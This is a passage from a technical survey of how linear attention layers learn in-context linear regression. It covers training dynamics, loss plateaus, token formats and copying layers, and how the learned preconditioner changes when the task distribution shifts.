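Lu, Lu and Nowicki (2024), in *Dynamical Behaviors of the Gradient Flows for In-Context Learning*, drop the other restrictions on M and c but keep u = b = 0. The start can be large, M need not be symmetric, and its sign can oppose that of c. They write κ for the conserved difference c² − ‖M‖² and show that every value of κ has exactly two attracting end points, with opposite signs and

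c² = (κ + √(κ² + 4‖A‖²))/2.

For κ = 0, this is the limit that Zhang and colleagues found. The only other critical points have c = 0 and Σ_i λ_i² m_i = 0. These are saddles, from which the loss falls in at least one direction. Training can end at a saddle only from a set of starting weights with probability zero, which includes the start at the beginning of this section. If κ is positive, there are no saddles, because c² cannot drop below κ. The condition on c_0 therefore simplified the earlier proof but isn't needed for convergence from almost all starting weights.

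Neither result covers a start with nonzero u and b when d is 2 or more. Lu and colleagues derive the full equations for that case but analyse them only for d = 1, where an alternative solution uses the outputs as keys and the inputs as values. For each value of the conserved quantity, they find two attracting points that use c and M and two that use u and b, all with the same loss. Saddles lie between these points, with c, M, u and b all nonzero. With ten context pairs, their formulas give a loss at the attracting points that is 17% of the loss from always answering zero, compared with 69% at the saddles. So in one dimension the starting weights determine which solution training finds, and starting with u = b = 0 rules out the alternative solution.

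In higher dimensions the exchanged solution is no longer a minimum, but u and b could still delay training. Near zero, the full equations simplify to

- dM/dt = cΣ² and dc/dt = Σ_i λ_i² m_i, whose fastest growth rate is ‖Σ²‖
- du/dt = Σ²b and db/dt = Σ²u, whose fastest growth rate is the largest λ_i².

For standard normal inputs, these rates are √d and 1. In ten dimensions, u and b grow only about fourfold while c and M grow a hundredfold, so training from a small random start should end up close to the path the theorems describe. This agrees with von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, where u and b start small but not at zero.

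The margin is much smaller when the inputs have unequal variances. For Σ = diag(4, 1), the rates are 16.03 and 16, so u and b can grow almost as fast as c and M along the first coordinate. The full loss also has critical points where c = 0, M = 0, and u and b both lie along one eigenvector of Σ. At these points, the layer has learned only that direction. A proof for general initializations would have to show that training does not get stuck at them. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether their result extends to ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which uses finite steps and random samples of tasks.

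### One merged matrix or separate keys and queries

These theorems treat W_KQ as a single trainable matrix. In practice W_K and W_Q are separate, which doesn't change the functions the layer can compute (as long as the matrices are large enough) but does change the path of training. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025, with a different Zhang as first author) compares the two versions on the same noiseless task. It allows several heads and again starts with u = b = 0.

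With merged weights, the layer is equivalent to a two-layer linear network. The network's inputs are the d² products of an entry of g = (1/n)Xy with an entry of the query, and each head multiplies two trainable quantities, c and M. The loss has critical points only at zero and at the global minimum. If the weights are initialized near zero, they stay there for a while, and then the loss drops abruptly.

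For standard normal inputs, Zhang, Singh and colleagues solve the whole course of training. In the limit of a small start, the layer's weights amount to a plain gradient step at every moment, with an effective step size p that obeys

dp/dt = 2√d · p(1 − p/η),

where η is the best step size. The solution is an S-shaped curve. For n = d = 10 and a start of size 0.01, p reaches a tenth of its final value at t = 1.17 and nine tenths at t = 1.87. A start ten times smaller delays the drop by 0.73 without making it any less steep. Stopping early therefore gives the construction with too small a step.

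When the inputs have more variance in some directions than in others, M near zero grows in proportion to Σ². It therefore gives the most weight at first to the directions with the largest variance, while the best preconditioner gives them the least. For Σ = diag(4, 1) and n = 10, the two diagonal entries first grow in a ratio of 16 to 1 and end in a ratio of about 1 to 3. From a start of size 0.01, the first entry of cM gets within 10% of its final value at about t = 0.3, when the loss has fallen from 5 to about 1.7. The second entry then needs seven or eight times as long, while the loss falls slowly towards 1.11. There is no second plateau, because c is already large and M has a nonzero gradient in every direction.

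With separate keys and queries, a head multiplies three trainable quantities. In the simplest case, each head has a single key vector k, a single query vector q and a corner entry c, and the layer predicts

ŷ = Σ_h c_h (g·k_h)(q_h·x_query),

where the sum runs over heads. Together the heads need at least d key-query pairs to reach the global minimum. Critical points are now plentiful. For each subset of the d eigenvectors of Σ, there is one at which the layer has learned exactly that subset, which gives 2^d different functions.

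From a small start, training visits only d + 1 of them. It learns the direction with the largest variance first and then works down the list, with a plateau in the loss before each drop. Zhang, Singh and colleagues reduce each episode to one equation for the head that is growing. In the notation used here, it is

dc/dt = λ_i²c²(1 − c³/a_i).

While c is small, its growth rate depends on c² instead of c, so the time a direction takes to emerge is proportional to 1/(c_0 λ_i²). A direction with a quarter of the variance takes about 16 times as long.

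### The weights on each plateau

During a plateau, each head either has learned one eigenvector direction or still has weights close to zero. A head that has learned direction i has both k and q along that eigenvector, each with length c, where c³ = a_i. It contributes c·k·qᵀ to the preconditioner, a matrix whose only nonzero entry in the eigenvector coordinates is a_i, in position i. The layer's preconditioner is therefore correct in the directions it has learned and close to zero in the others.

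Zhang, Singh and colleagues checked this in simulations with d = 4, n = 31, four heads, and variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The losses on the plateaus, the growth of the corner entries and the alignment of the keys matched the theory well. The theory's formulas give the following values.

| Directions learned | Loss | Diagonal of the preconditioner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.641 | 2.25, 0, 0, 0 |
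| 2 | 0.377 | 2.25, 2.92, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.210 | 2.25, 2.92, 4.19, 0 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 2.25, 2.92, 4.19, 7.38 |

Training learns the largest entry of the best preconditioner last, because that entry corresponds to the direction in which the inputs vary least. By the last plateau, 91% of the total reduction in loss has occurred, but the preconditioner is still missing this entry, and its distance from the final matrix is 80% of that matrix's norm. Someone who stopped there because the loss looked flat would find weights that clearly differ from the construction, even though nothing had gone wrong with the training.

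Zhang, Singh and colleagues describe the stopped layer as performing principal component regression, which fits a linear model using only the directions in which the inputs vary most. This description is approximately correct for long prompts. Ordinary principal component regression finds those directions from the data it is given, whereas the layer uses fixed directions learned from the training distribution. Their description of the fully trained layer as least squares is also approximate, since least squares would have no error on these tasks and the layer's loss is 0.136.

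Whether a single head matches the construction depends on the version. With separate rank-one heads, only the sum of the heads resembles the full construction. With merged weights and a small initialization, a conservation law for two-layer networks keeps the matrices M of all heads proportional to one another. At the end of training, every head has a multiple of A in its input block, so each head alone matches the construction up to scale.

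### The rank of the heads

A head whose keys have R entries contains R key-query pairs (k, q) that share one corner entry c. A new head starts learning slowly because c, k and q are all small. Once c has grown, the head's other pairs get a much larger gradient and grow exponentially, so learning them causes only a short plateau in the loss, or none.

In simulations with eight input dimensions, Zhang, Singh and colleagues found clear plateaus only when the number of learned directions was a multiple of R:

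- R = 1: plateaus at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 learned directions
- R = 2: plateaus at 0, 2, 4 and 6
- R = 4: plateaus at 0 and 4
- R = 8: a plateau at 0 only.

With R = 4, the second plateau has a loss of about 0.36, on the way to a final value of 0.21.

If the heads have fewer than d pairs in total, and u and b are zero, the layer can't reach the full construction however long it trains. With r pairs, it does best by learning the r directions of largest variance, each with its correct entry of A. Training then ends where a larger layer would plateau before improving further. With standard normal inputs, all directions are equally good. For n = d = 10, the lowest loss a single head with five-entry keys can reach is 7.62, compared with 5.24 for a full-rank head.

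Zhang, Singh and colleagues also found that larger starting weights shortened every plateau. At the largest sizes they tried, the loss fell smoothly from the beginning in both the merged and the separate version. When they put the softmax back and changed nothing else, the merged version still showed one abrupt drop in the loss, and the version with separate rank-one keys and queries still showed several, with slow progress between them. These softmax results come from simulations, with no theory to support them, and they describe the loss rather than the weights.

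### Why the wait depends on the random seed

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single head with separate, full-size key and query matrices. By the rule for R, such a layer should have one plateau at the start and then a single main drop. Their runs look like this, except that the plateau's length varies a lot with the random seed.

The order of the growth equation is a likely reason. Halving the starting size only adds a fixed delay when the weights are merged, but it doubles the wait when c, k and q are trained separately. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained W_V and P separately, so four small matrices have to grow together, and under gradient flow halving all of them would quadruple the wait. Small differences between random starts could therefore cause large differences in the wait. Also, in about half of all random starts, c and the sum of the diagonal entries of M have opposite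 signs, and one of them has to pass through zero before the layer can make progress.

Von Oswald and colleagues report that the plateaus disappear when the layer has two heads. One full-rank head can implement the whole construction, so the layer can leave the plateau as soon as either head does. The chance that both heads start with opposing signs within them is about a quarter, so a second head would make long plateaus less common but not eliminate them. In simulations by Zhang, Singh and colleagues, the initial plateau remained even with nine full-rank heads.

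Part of the difference may come from the optimiser. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so it can take sizeable steps even where the gradient is tiny. The waiting times calculated for gradient flow therefore don't apply to Adam. The explanation of the seeds is plausible, but nobody has tested it on those runs.

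## How inputs and outputs are packed into tokens

The theorems and weight comparisons so far all use concatenated tokens, each of which contains both x_i and y_i. Garg and colleagues instead wrote their prompts as an alternating sequence, x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2 and so on up to x_query. This is closer to text, where a question and its answer occupy different tokens. A single linear layer can take a gradient step when the tokens are concatenated, but it can learn nothing useful from the examples when they alternate.

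### Why a pair has to share a token

A gradient step from zero needs the sum Σ_i y_i x_i. A linear layer sees the context only through Σ_i e_i e_iᵀ, and each term of this sum multiplies the entries of one token with each other, never with those of another token. If y_i and x_i share a token, their product is in the sum. Suppose instead that each pair takes up two tokens, (x_i, 0) and (0, y_i), and that the query is (x_query, 0) as before. The sum over the context tokens is then

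[ Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ, 0 ; 0, Σ_i y_i² ].

The blocks that held Σ_i y_i x_i are now zero. With (u, c) again as the last row of W_PV (including the sign flip), and M and bᵀ as the relevant blocks of W_KQ, the prediction becomes

ŷ = (1/n) [ uᵀXXᵀM x_query + c (Σ_i y_i²)(b·x_query) ].

Replacing w by −w reverses the target but leaves this prediction unchanged. Since w and −w are equally likely, the layer's best prediction is always zero. Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024) use the same sign change in *Benefits of Transformer* to explain why single-layer models fail when inputs and outputs are in separate tokens.

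In the earlier example, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) have outputs 2 and 1, and the hidden vector is (2, −1). If the two outputs are swapped, the hidden vector is (1, 1). Both prompts have the same XXᵀ and the same Σ_i y_i², which is 5, so the layer can't distinguish them. Concatenated tokens would also give the layer Σ_i y_i x_i, which is (3, 1) for the first prompt and (3, 2) for the second.

Adding layers alone doesn't help, because attention without position information or a mask treats its tokens as an unordered set. Exchanging two output tokens doesn't change the set, so a stack of any depth makes the same prediction before and after the exchange.

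Position information doesn't help a single linear layer either. Attaching a position code p_i to each token adds products such as y_i p_i to the sum, but still not y_i x_i. Each new term in the prediction that contains an output is y_i times a fixed linear function of the query. Because x_i averages to zero and enters such a term only once, through y_i = w·x_i, the term is uncorrelated with the target. When inputs and outputs are in separate tokens, the model therefore needs both a second layer and some way to tell which output belongs to which input.

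### Copying the output into the input's token

Von Oswald and colleagues combine the two in their Proposition 3. A first attention layer copies each output into the token of its input, and a second layer can then take the gradient step on the concatenated tokens. In the construction, the position code p_j has a 1 in entry j and zeros elsewhere, and each token carries its code below its content. The first layer then works as follows:

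1. The key of each token is its own position code.
2. The query vector of token j is the code of the next position, p_{j+1}.
3. Their dot product is 1 for token j + 1 and 0 for every other token, so token j receives only the value of its neighbour.
4. That value is the neighbour's content minus p_j, so adding it to token j replaces the position code with the content.

An input token that held x_i and a position code now holds x_i and y_i. But each output token also collects the next input, x_{i+1}. Since inputs and outputs occupy the same entries in this format, the second layer would treat y_i as an input and x_{i+1} as its output. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest using a second head to remove the output tokens by subtracting them from themselves. In language they might be worth keeping, because any two neighbouring tokens can serve as an input and an output.

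Proposition 3 also covers a first layer with the softmax, but the position codes in the keys then need a larger scale. With ten pairs and a query, there are 21 tokens, so a dot product of 1 for the neighbour and 0 for every other token would give the neighbour a softmax weight of only about 0.12, far from a copy. Multiplying the keys by ten raises the weight to 0.999.

Here, each input token copies the output from the token that follows it. A language model normally has a causal mask, which lets each token receive information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the output token would have to copy the preceding input instead. The second layer works the same way whichever of the two tokens holds the pair.

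### Two layers trained on alternating tokens

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer attention network on alternating tokens to see whether it would learn to copy. Its loss fell to that of one gradient step, not two, as expected if the first layer is used for copying. Training took about ten times as long as with concatenated tokens, and its speed varied widely between random seeds.

To see what the first layer was doing, they took the derivatives of its output at each token with respect to the input tokens and tracked their average size during training. Shortly before the loss dropped, the output at token j became sensitive to token j + 1, while its sensitivity to the other tokens stayed low. This timing supports the copying explanation, since the second layer can't take a useful gradient descent step until each input is in the same token as its output.

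This is weaker evidence than a match of weights. A large derivative means that the neighbour affects the output, but the output could contain either a copy of y_i beside x_i or a mixture of the two from which neither can be recovered. The final loss makes such a mixture unlikely. But equal losses are also weaker evidence here than they were for one layer. A single linear layer on concatenated tokens cannot reach a lower loss than the gradient step, and if it reaches the same loss, it must make the same predictions. A two-layer network with a softmax may well be able to reach a lower loss than gradient descent, so it could have the same loss while making different errors. Von Oswald and colleagues did not compare this network's weights with the two constructions, and they call the findings preliminary.

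The experiment also worked only with the softmax in the first layer. Proposition 3 gives suitable weights for a linear first layer when the position codes are perpendicular, so either training failed to find those weights or the codes were not perpendicular. The paper's appendix lists standard position codes with 20 entries. If the prompts had ten pairs, as in most of the experiments, there were 21 tokens, and 21 nonzero vectors with 20 entries cannot all be perpendicular to each other. A linear layer that uses the codes to select a neighbouring token would then generally give some weight to other tokens, whereas the softmax can suppress that weight by exponentiating the differences between scores. This explanation is a guess, but later work with perpendicular codes fits it.

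*Phase Transitions in Attention*, a theoretical paper from 2026, isolates the copying step by comparing softmax and linear attention on one task, in which each token has to attend to the token before it. Since the task is the same and there is no regression layer, any difference in how abruptly the copying emerges must come from the softmax.

### Linear attention in every layer

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained networks with inputs and outputs in separate tokens, using linear attention throughout. They used the perpendicular position codes from Proposition 3. They fixed many blocks of the weights at zero in advance so that the layer processes inputs, outputs and positions separately. The prompt ends with a blank token, where the network outputs its prediction.

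Within these limits, their Theorem 1 describes a family of weights that contains critical points of the training loss. The part of the first layer that uses positions joins each input to its output and copies the query's input into the blank token. The remaining L − 1 layers of an L-layer network then perform GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step to speed up convergence. Because all-zero weights also belong to the family and are a critical point, the theorem as stated gives little information about training, and the trained weights are better evidence.

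These weights include a matrix that determines how strongly each position attends to every other position. With ten pairs, it would be a 22 × 22 matrix with 484 entries. The theorem's family allows nonzero entries only in 2 × 2 blocks along the diagonal, one for each pair and one for the query, and the blocks for the context pairs are identical. Dong and colleagues' heat map of the learned matrix closely matches this pattern. Their restrictions on the weights separated positions from contents from the start but did not impose the block pattern, so the model must have learned the pairing during training.

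They also compared losses for d = 4, keeping the best of several random seeds. An L-layer network on separate tokens always did worse than an L-layer network on concatenated tokens, but better than an (L − 1)-layer one. So having to join the pairs raises the loss less than removing a layer does. The first layer can transform the inputs while it joins the pairs, because a linear layer adds the weights that come from content to those that come from position. Dong and colleagues describe this as half a step of gradient descent.

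Von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer network showed no such gain over a single step. One likely reason is that its softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so a head that puts nearly all its weight on the neighbouring token has almost none left for transforming the inputs.

Two variations led to the same solution. Dong and colleagues put a blank token between each input and output to represent the arrow in a prompt like "hot → cold", and the loss stayed almost the same. They also extended the theorem to inputs and outputs that occupy the same entries, as in Proposition 3. In this setup, the first layer moves each input into the token of its output.

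### Pairing with a causal mask alone

Besides position codes, a causal mask provides some information about position, because later tokens can attend to more of the prompt than earlier ones. *Theoretical Understanding of In-Context Learning in Shallow Transformers with Unstructured Data*, a revised version of Xing and colleagues' paper, proves that two layers can use this information.

In the proof, the first layer's key-query product is zero, so its softmax gives equal weight to every visible token. Each token receives the average of itself and everything before it. After the update, the second output token contains

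(¼x_1 + ¼x_2, ¼y_1 + 5/4 y_2).

It mixes both pairs, but y_2 has a larger coefficient than y_1. When a linear second layer multiplies the entries of each token and sums the results, the products y_i x_i from matching pairs get more weight than those from mismatched pairs. The network approximately takes a gradient step that weights pair i by about 1/i − 1/(2n), so the first pairs in the prompt count much more than the last. Even without the mismatched products, 30 pairs with these weights average out random variation only about as well as eight equally weighted pairs.

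The error from the mismatched products also shrinks very slowly as n grows. Xing and colleagues show that it is of order √d/log n, which is about 0.66 for the prompts in their experiments (d = 5, n = 30), where the outputs have a standard deviation of 1. The theorem therefore explains how pairing is possible without position codes, but not how well it works at this size.

In the experiments, the two-layer network learned from the examples when it had a mask, but removing either the mask or the second layer made it fail. Fixing the first layer's key-query product at zero made little difference to the network without position codes, so that network, too, apparently mixes the tokens instead of matching them.

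With position codes the matching improves considerably. Xing and colleagues compared three two-layer networks after 500,000 training steps, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1:

| Position codes | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| none | 0.485 |
| one shared by both tokens of a pair, perpendicular to those of other pairs | 0.199 |
| fully trainable | 0.188 |

The best single linear layer on concatenated tokens would have an error of (d + 1)/(n + d + 1), or 0.167, after 30 pairs. If the errors in the table are also for a query after all 30 pairs, the networks with position codes come close to one gradient step. Xing and colleagues also prove that the shared codes can work. If the codes are large enough and n is smaller than d, then as d grows, each output token in the first layer approaches an even split of its weight between its own input and itself, with almost none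 on other pairs.

Xing and colleagues conclude that the mask is crucial, but von Oswald and colleagues' network copied from later tokens and so can't have had a causal mask. The training loss explains the difference. Xing and colleagues train on predictions for every input in the prompt, so without a mask the network can look up each answer in the next token. It then reaches almost zero training loss but fails when the answer isn't there. Von Oswald and colleagues train only on the final query, whose answer is never in the prompt, so the network can't copy it.

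### The query's zero and the query's place in the sum

With concatenated tokens, the query token is usually (x_query, 0), where the 0 could mean either that the output is unknown or that it is actually 0. If the sum over tokens includes the query, the query in effect becomes an extra context pair with output 0.

Leaving the query token unmasked is harmless in a single hand-built layer that starts from w_0 = 0, but it matters in the next layer. The first step changes the query's slot from 0 to −Δw·x_query, which is the remaining error on a context pair (x_query, 0). A stack without a mask therefore performs gradient descent on n + 1 pairs, one of which is the query with an incorrect target of 0.

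In the earlier worked example with the query (1, 2), the prediction was 2.5 after one step and 1.25 after two, and the exact fit predicted 0. Including the query in the sum changes the second prediction by −(η/n)·2.5·‖x_query‖² = −6.25, from 1.25 to −5. The effect is unusually large because there are only two context pairs. For standard normal inputs with n = d = 10 and the best single-step η, the extra term still removes nearly half of the first step's prediction on average. It becomes negligible only when n is much larger than d.

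Many papers avoid the problem by leaving the query out of the sum. Dong and colleagues do this, as does *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024), which restricts attention to the n context tokens. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) also uses a partial mask, in a network built to return the least-squares prediction for one-dimensional inputs with an intercept. That prediction depends on the average context input and the average context output, and counting the query as another example would change both averages.

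With a softmax, whether the query token can attend to itself matters even in a single layer. If the key-query product is close to the identity, the query's dot product with itself is usually larger than with any context input. The query would then give most of its attention to the zero in its own output slot, which pulls the prediction towards zero. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) uses a mask that excludes the current token as well as later ones. The model needs no position codes, because each input shares a token with its output and the order of the pairs doesn't matter.

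The zero itself is also a choice, equivalent to the starting guess w_0 = 0, and a trainable guess could replace it.

### How much the format builds in

Wibisono and Wang (2023), in *On the Role of Unstructured Training Data in Transformers' In-Context Learning Capabilities*, object that theories of in-context learning mostly assume known input-output pairs. With such pairs, even a single attention layer without the softmax can do well, but the data Transformers are usually trained on rarely contain them. Xing and colleagues also call the format that concatenates each input with its output "not realistic".

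The objection is serious for the comparison of weights. Concatenation pairs each output with its input, and fixed slots identify which numbers are outputs. Σ_i y_i x_i is then the only part of the layer's sum that changes sign with w, so it is the only part that can help predict the target. In this format, a linear layer can do better than always predicting zero only by using this term, which is also the basis of a gradient step. Training still has to find the right matrix to put between Σ_i y_i x_i and the query, but the format and the architecture already rule out most alternatives.

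Before Wibisono and Wang's paper, von Oswald and colleagues had raised the question of token format and suggested that a model could learn a copying layer that produces the concatenated tokens. The experiments on separate tokens support this. A model can learn to concatenate tokens during training, so the data need not be assumed to arrive in that form, and a later layer can then take the gradient step. But only Dong and colleagues compare the weights that join the tokens with a predicted pattern, and they fix much of the network's structure beforehand.

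The prompts in these experiments are still very regular. Each output immediately follows its input, so a layer can learn the pairing as a fixed pattern of positions and use it for every prompt. In *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023), the position codes also contain the number of the pair and a marker that distinguishes inputs from outputs. In ordinary text, questions and answers vary in length and may be far apart, so a model can't pair them by copying from a fixed distance and has to work out the pairing from the content.

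Dong and colleagues looked for a similar division between layers in pretrained language models, using prompts made of short word pairs. They measured how much the attention between each two tokens mattered for the answer by multiplying each attention weight by the derivative of the loss. In layer 10, the output tokens drew mainly on their own pairs. In layer 12, the final arrow drew on the output tokens from the whole prompt. This is consistent with joining the pairs first and combining them later. But like the derivatives in the two-layer experiment, the measure shows which tokens matter, not what the model computes from them, so it can't distinguish a gradient step from another way of combining the examples.

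Both formats remain in use. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) uses concatenated tokens with a zero in the query's output slot, in a linear model simple enough for proofs. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses two tokens per pair and trainable position codes, in a two-layer Transformer with softmax attention, MLPs and 2.65 million parameters. The construction no longer predicts particular values for two small matrices in such a network, because the network can spread the pairing of inputs with outputs, the gradient step and any other computation over many heads and layers.

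## What happens to the match when the training tasks change

The construction matches the best weights when the hidden vectors are spread evenly around zero, all prompts share one input covariance, and training keeps supplying new tasks. Researchers have since changed each of these conditions while keeping one layer and concatenated tokens. The trained layer sometimes still takes a gradient step, but with a different preconditioner, and sometimes computes something else.

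### Tasks with a shared mean

Suppose that the hidden vectors come from N(w̄, I), where w̄ is not zero, so that all tasks have something in common. A good learner would start from w̄ and predict

ŷ = w̄·x_query + (η/n) Σ_i (y_i − w̄·x_i)(x_i·x_query).

A linear layer that receives the query as (x_query, 0) can't do this. Its prediction is

ŷ = (1/n) Σ_i (u·x_i + c y_i)(x_iᵀMx_query + y_i b·x_query),

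with u and c from W_PV and M and b from W_KQ, as before. Every term multiplies two entries of a context token. If all the context pairs were zero, the layer would return zero whatever its weights, while gradient descent from w̄ would return w̄·x_query. The hand-built layer needs its starting vector in two places, the last row of W_PV and the query's slot, and training controls only the first.

Filling in only the first place gives a higher loss than leaving both empty. For example, with n = d = 10, standard normal inputs, no noise and w̄ = (2, …, 2), the exact losses are as follows.

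| Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|
| always zero | 50 |
| u = −c w̄, as in the construction, but zero in the query slot | 45.24 |
| best plain step from zero | 26.19 |
| best preconditioned step from zero | 14.97 |
| best single head, with u and b free | 14.43 |
| best step from w̄ | 5.24 |

(The fifth row assumes that the weights treat all directions perpendicular to w̄ alike.)

Most of the improvement available to the layer comes from the preconditioner. A gradient step from zero depends on the task prior only through the average of wwᵀ, which is now I + w̄w̄ᵀ, so the shared mean has the same effect as large task variance along w̄. The best preconditioner has an entry of 0.82 along w̄ and 0.16 in every orthogonal direction, instead of 0.476 in all directions.

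The layer can do slightly better by approximating the missing guess, w̄·x_query. The sum Σ y_i² is always positive, so if b points along w̄, the term that multiplies this sum by b·x_query is a positive multiple of w̄·x_query. Once b supplies part of the guess, subtracting part of the guess from the outputs lowers the loss, so u moves towards −c w̄. In the example, the best u is about a third of the way to −c w̄. The loss falls only from 14.97 to 14.43 because Σ y_i², and therefore the approximation, varies from prompt to prompt. The resulting layer no longer takes a gradient step on the squared error, since its prediction contains terms with no output and terms with a squared output.

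In *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024) prove that a single head can't avoid this loss. For standard normal inputs, its lowest loss exceeds that of the best step from w̄ by at least 2‖w̄‖²/(3(n + 1)). In the example, this lower bound is 2.4 and the actual gap is about 9.2. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n because (1/n)XXᵀ is close to the identity in a long prompt, so one step nearly recovers w from any starting point, including zero.

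### An MLP that adds the guess

Zhang, Wu and Bartlett remove the gap by putting a linear MLP after the attention layer. The skip connection carries x_query through the attention layer unchanged, so an MLP whose last row is (w̄ᵀ, 1) can add w̄·x_query to the prediction, and the lowest loss no longer depends on w̄. They also prove that all the best weights compute one preconditioned step from w̄ if the tasks vary in at least two directions that the inputs reach. The preconditioner is the same as for tasks with mean zero. If the input covariance has full rank, the entries that matter are again unique up to one scale factor.

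This is still the same construction with a different starting point for gradient descent, but the comparison has to include the MLP weights. The prediction now depends on the last row of the product of the MLP matrix and W_PV, and that row has to be a multiple of (−w̄ᵀ, 1). In one solution that Zhang, Wu and Bartlett give, W_PV has −I in its upper left block and 1 in its corner, and the MLP combines them into the required row. The upper rows of W_PV, which have no effect in a bare attention layer, therefore affect the prediction here. Comparing W_PV alone with the hand-built matrix would wrongly show a mismatch.

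Their convergence proof covers gradient flow on the starting vector and the preconditioner, not on the attention and MLP weights that produce them. They also trained a six-layer GPT-2 model, with softmax attention, on 40 context pairs in 20 dimensions. When w̄ was 0, the loss was 0.003 with MLPs and 0.024 without them. When every entry of w̄ was 10, the losses were 0.013 and 8.871. Even 8.871 is small compared with the loss from always answering zero, so the network without MLPs somehow represented most of the shared mean.

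### A trainable guess in the query slot

The other remedy is to fill the slot with an initial guess at the query's output. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, call this guess the "initialization", a term that here does not refer to the weights at the start of training. They trained linear attention layers with Adam for 5,000 updates, each on 2,048 tasks, with ten context pairs in ten dimensions and the prior N(w̄, I).

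With w̄ = (2, …, 2) and zero in the slot, adding heads lowered the loss substantially up to d + 1 = 11 heads and hardly at all after that. Xie and colleagues prove that the lowest possible loss stops falling at d + 1 heads, because that many heads can already compute any linear combination of the entries of Σ e_i e_iᵀ for each coordinate of the query. Some gap to the step from w̄ remained, and with 11 heads it grew roughly in proportion to ‖w̄‖² and disappeared only for w̄ = 0.

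The layer's formula explains both results. With eleven heads, the layer can approximate a constant much more steadily by using the average of the squared input entries over all pairs and coordinates. Multiplying w̄·x_query by this average, suitably scaled, leaves a gap of at most 2‖w̄‖²/(nd + 2). In the example this is 0.78, compared with 9.2 for one head. The average still varies a little, and no number of heads can make it a true constant.

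In one theorem, Xie and colleagues make the stronger claim that for nonzero w̄ and infinitely long prompts the loss has only trivial critical points. This can't be right, because in that limit (1/n)XXᵀ equals the identity, so the plain construction with η = 1 predicts every query perfectly. Its weights have zero loss, which makes them a minimum and so a critical point. The proof treats the context tokens as independent, although all their outputs come from the same w.

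Xie and colleagues fix this by setting the slot to v·x_query, where v is a vector of d trainable numbers. With this change, a single head reached the loss of the step from w̄, and its predictions and their derivatives with respect to the query came to match those of gradient descent. Xie and colleagues did not compare the weights themselves, and only conjectured that the step from w̄ is the global minimum. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett's theorem proves this for normal data, because their model and Xie's both predict the dot product of a trainable vector with the query, plus the output of one attention layer. For standard normal inputs and this prior, the best preconditioner is a multiple of the identity, so both models learn the same step of plain gradient descent.

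Xie and colleagues also tested two language models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on a sentence-similarity task. The models' errors fell when each question came with an initial guess. But the guesses came from a separate network trained on labelled similarity scores, so they gave the models extra information. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that these models refine a guess by gradient descent.

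### Inputs whose spread changes from prompt to prompt

A trained layer applies the same preconditioner A to every prompt. In a long prompt whose inputs have covariance Σ, the vector (1/n)Xy is close to Σw, so the layer predicts approximately wᵀΣAx_query. This is correct for all tasks only if A = Σ⁻¹, so the same A cannot be correct for all tasks when the covariance differs between prompts.

A layer trained on long prompts with standard normal inputs has A close to the identity. If the variance of the inputs doubles at test time, the layer predicts about twice the right answer, even with longer prompts. This is as bad as always predicting zero, and if the variance triples, the error is four times as large.

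Training on a mixture of variances produces a compromise. Suppose a prompt's inputs have variance 1 or 3 with equal probability. For long prompts, the best multiple of the identity is the average squared variance divided by the average cubed variance, or 5/14 ≈ 0.36. The best multiple would be 1 for prompts with variance 1 alone and 1/3 for prompts with variance 3 alone. The layer's loss is therefore 41% of the loss from always predicting zero on the variance-1 prompts, but only 0.5% on the variance-3 prompts. It fits the high-variance prompts better because their outputs are larger and contribute more to the training loss.

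If half the prompts have covariance diag(4, 1) and half have diag(1, 4), the best compromise is a preconditioner of about 0.26·I. The trained weights then match the plain construction exactly, even though different step sizes in the two directions would work better for every individual prompt.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett show that gradient flow still reaches a global minimum when the covariance varies between training prompts. However, the trained layer fails on new prompts even when the covariance shifts only mildly. In their experiments, large nonlinear Transformers were more robust, especially after training on varied covariances. The single layer's weights still match the construction despite this failure. The layer takes one preconditioned gradient step from zero, but the step isn't tailored to any particular prompt.

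Other shifts do much less harm. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett show that with long prompts in both training and testing, the trained layer's error approaches that of the best linear predictor, whatever the length of the hidden vector and even if the outputs are noisy or the targets are nonlinear. The layer also tolerates queries from a different distribution if the prompt is long enough.

The length of the training prompts also affects the preconditioner. With standard normal inputs and n = d = 10, the layer learns a step size of 0.476. If it is later given unlimited pairs, it predicts only 0.476 times the right answer, and its loss is 27% of the loss from always predicting zero. This remaining loss falls roughly as the inverse square of the training prompt's length.

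### A fixed set of tasks

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained on fixed sets of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tasks. The layer's formula gives an estimate of how far the best weights for such a set should be from the construction.

If each task's context pairs and query stay fixed, the task gives the layer only one number to fit. With u = b = 0, training amounts to an ordinary linear regression with d² = 100 unknowns, the entries of the preconditioner. In a regression on N normally distributed examples, estimating p unknowns raises the error on new data by a fraction p/(N − p − 1). This standard formula is only a rough guide here because the products of inputs and outputs are not normally distributed.

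| Fixed tasks | Expected rise in loss on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 128 | 370% |
| 512 | 24% |
| 2,048 | 5% |
| 8,192 | 1.2% |

These figures assume that training reaches the lowest loss on the fixed set. With 128 tasks, the preconditioner then mostly fits chance features of the sampled tasks, and it should be far from a multiple of the identity. With 8,192 tasks, the loss rises by only 1.2%, but that still allows the fitted vectors to differ from those of the ideal step by about a tenth of their length. Starting from small weights and stopping early would keep the weights closer to the construction.

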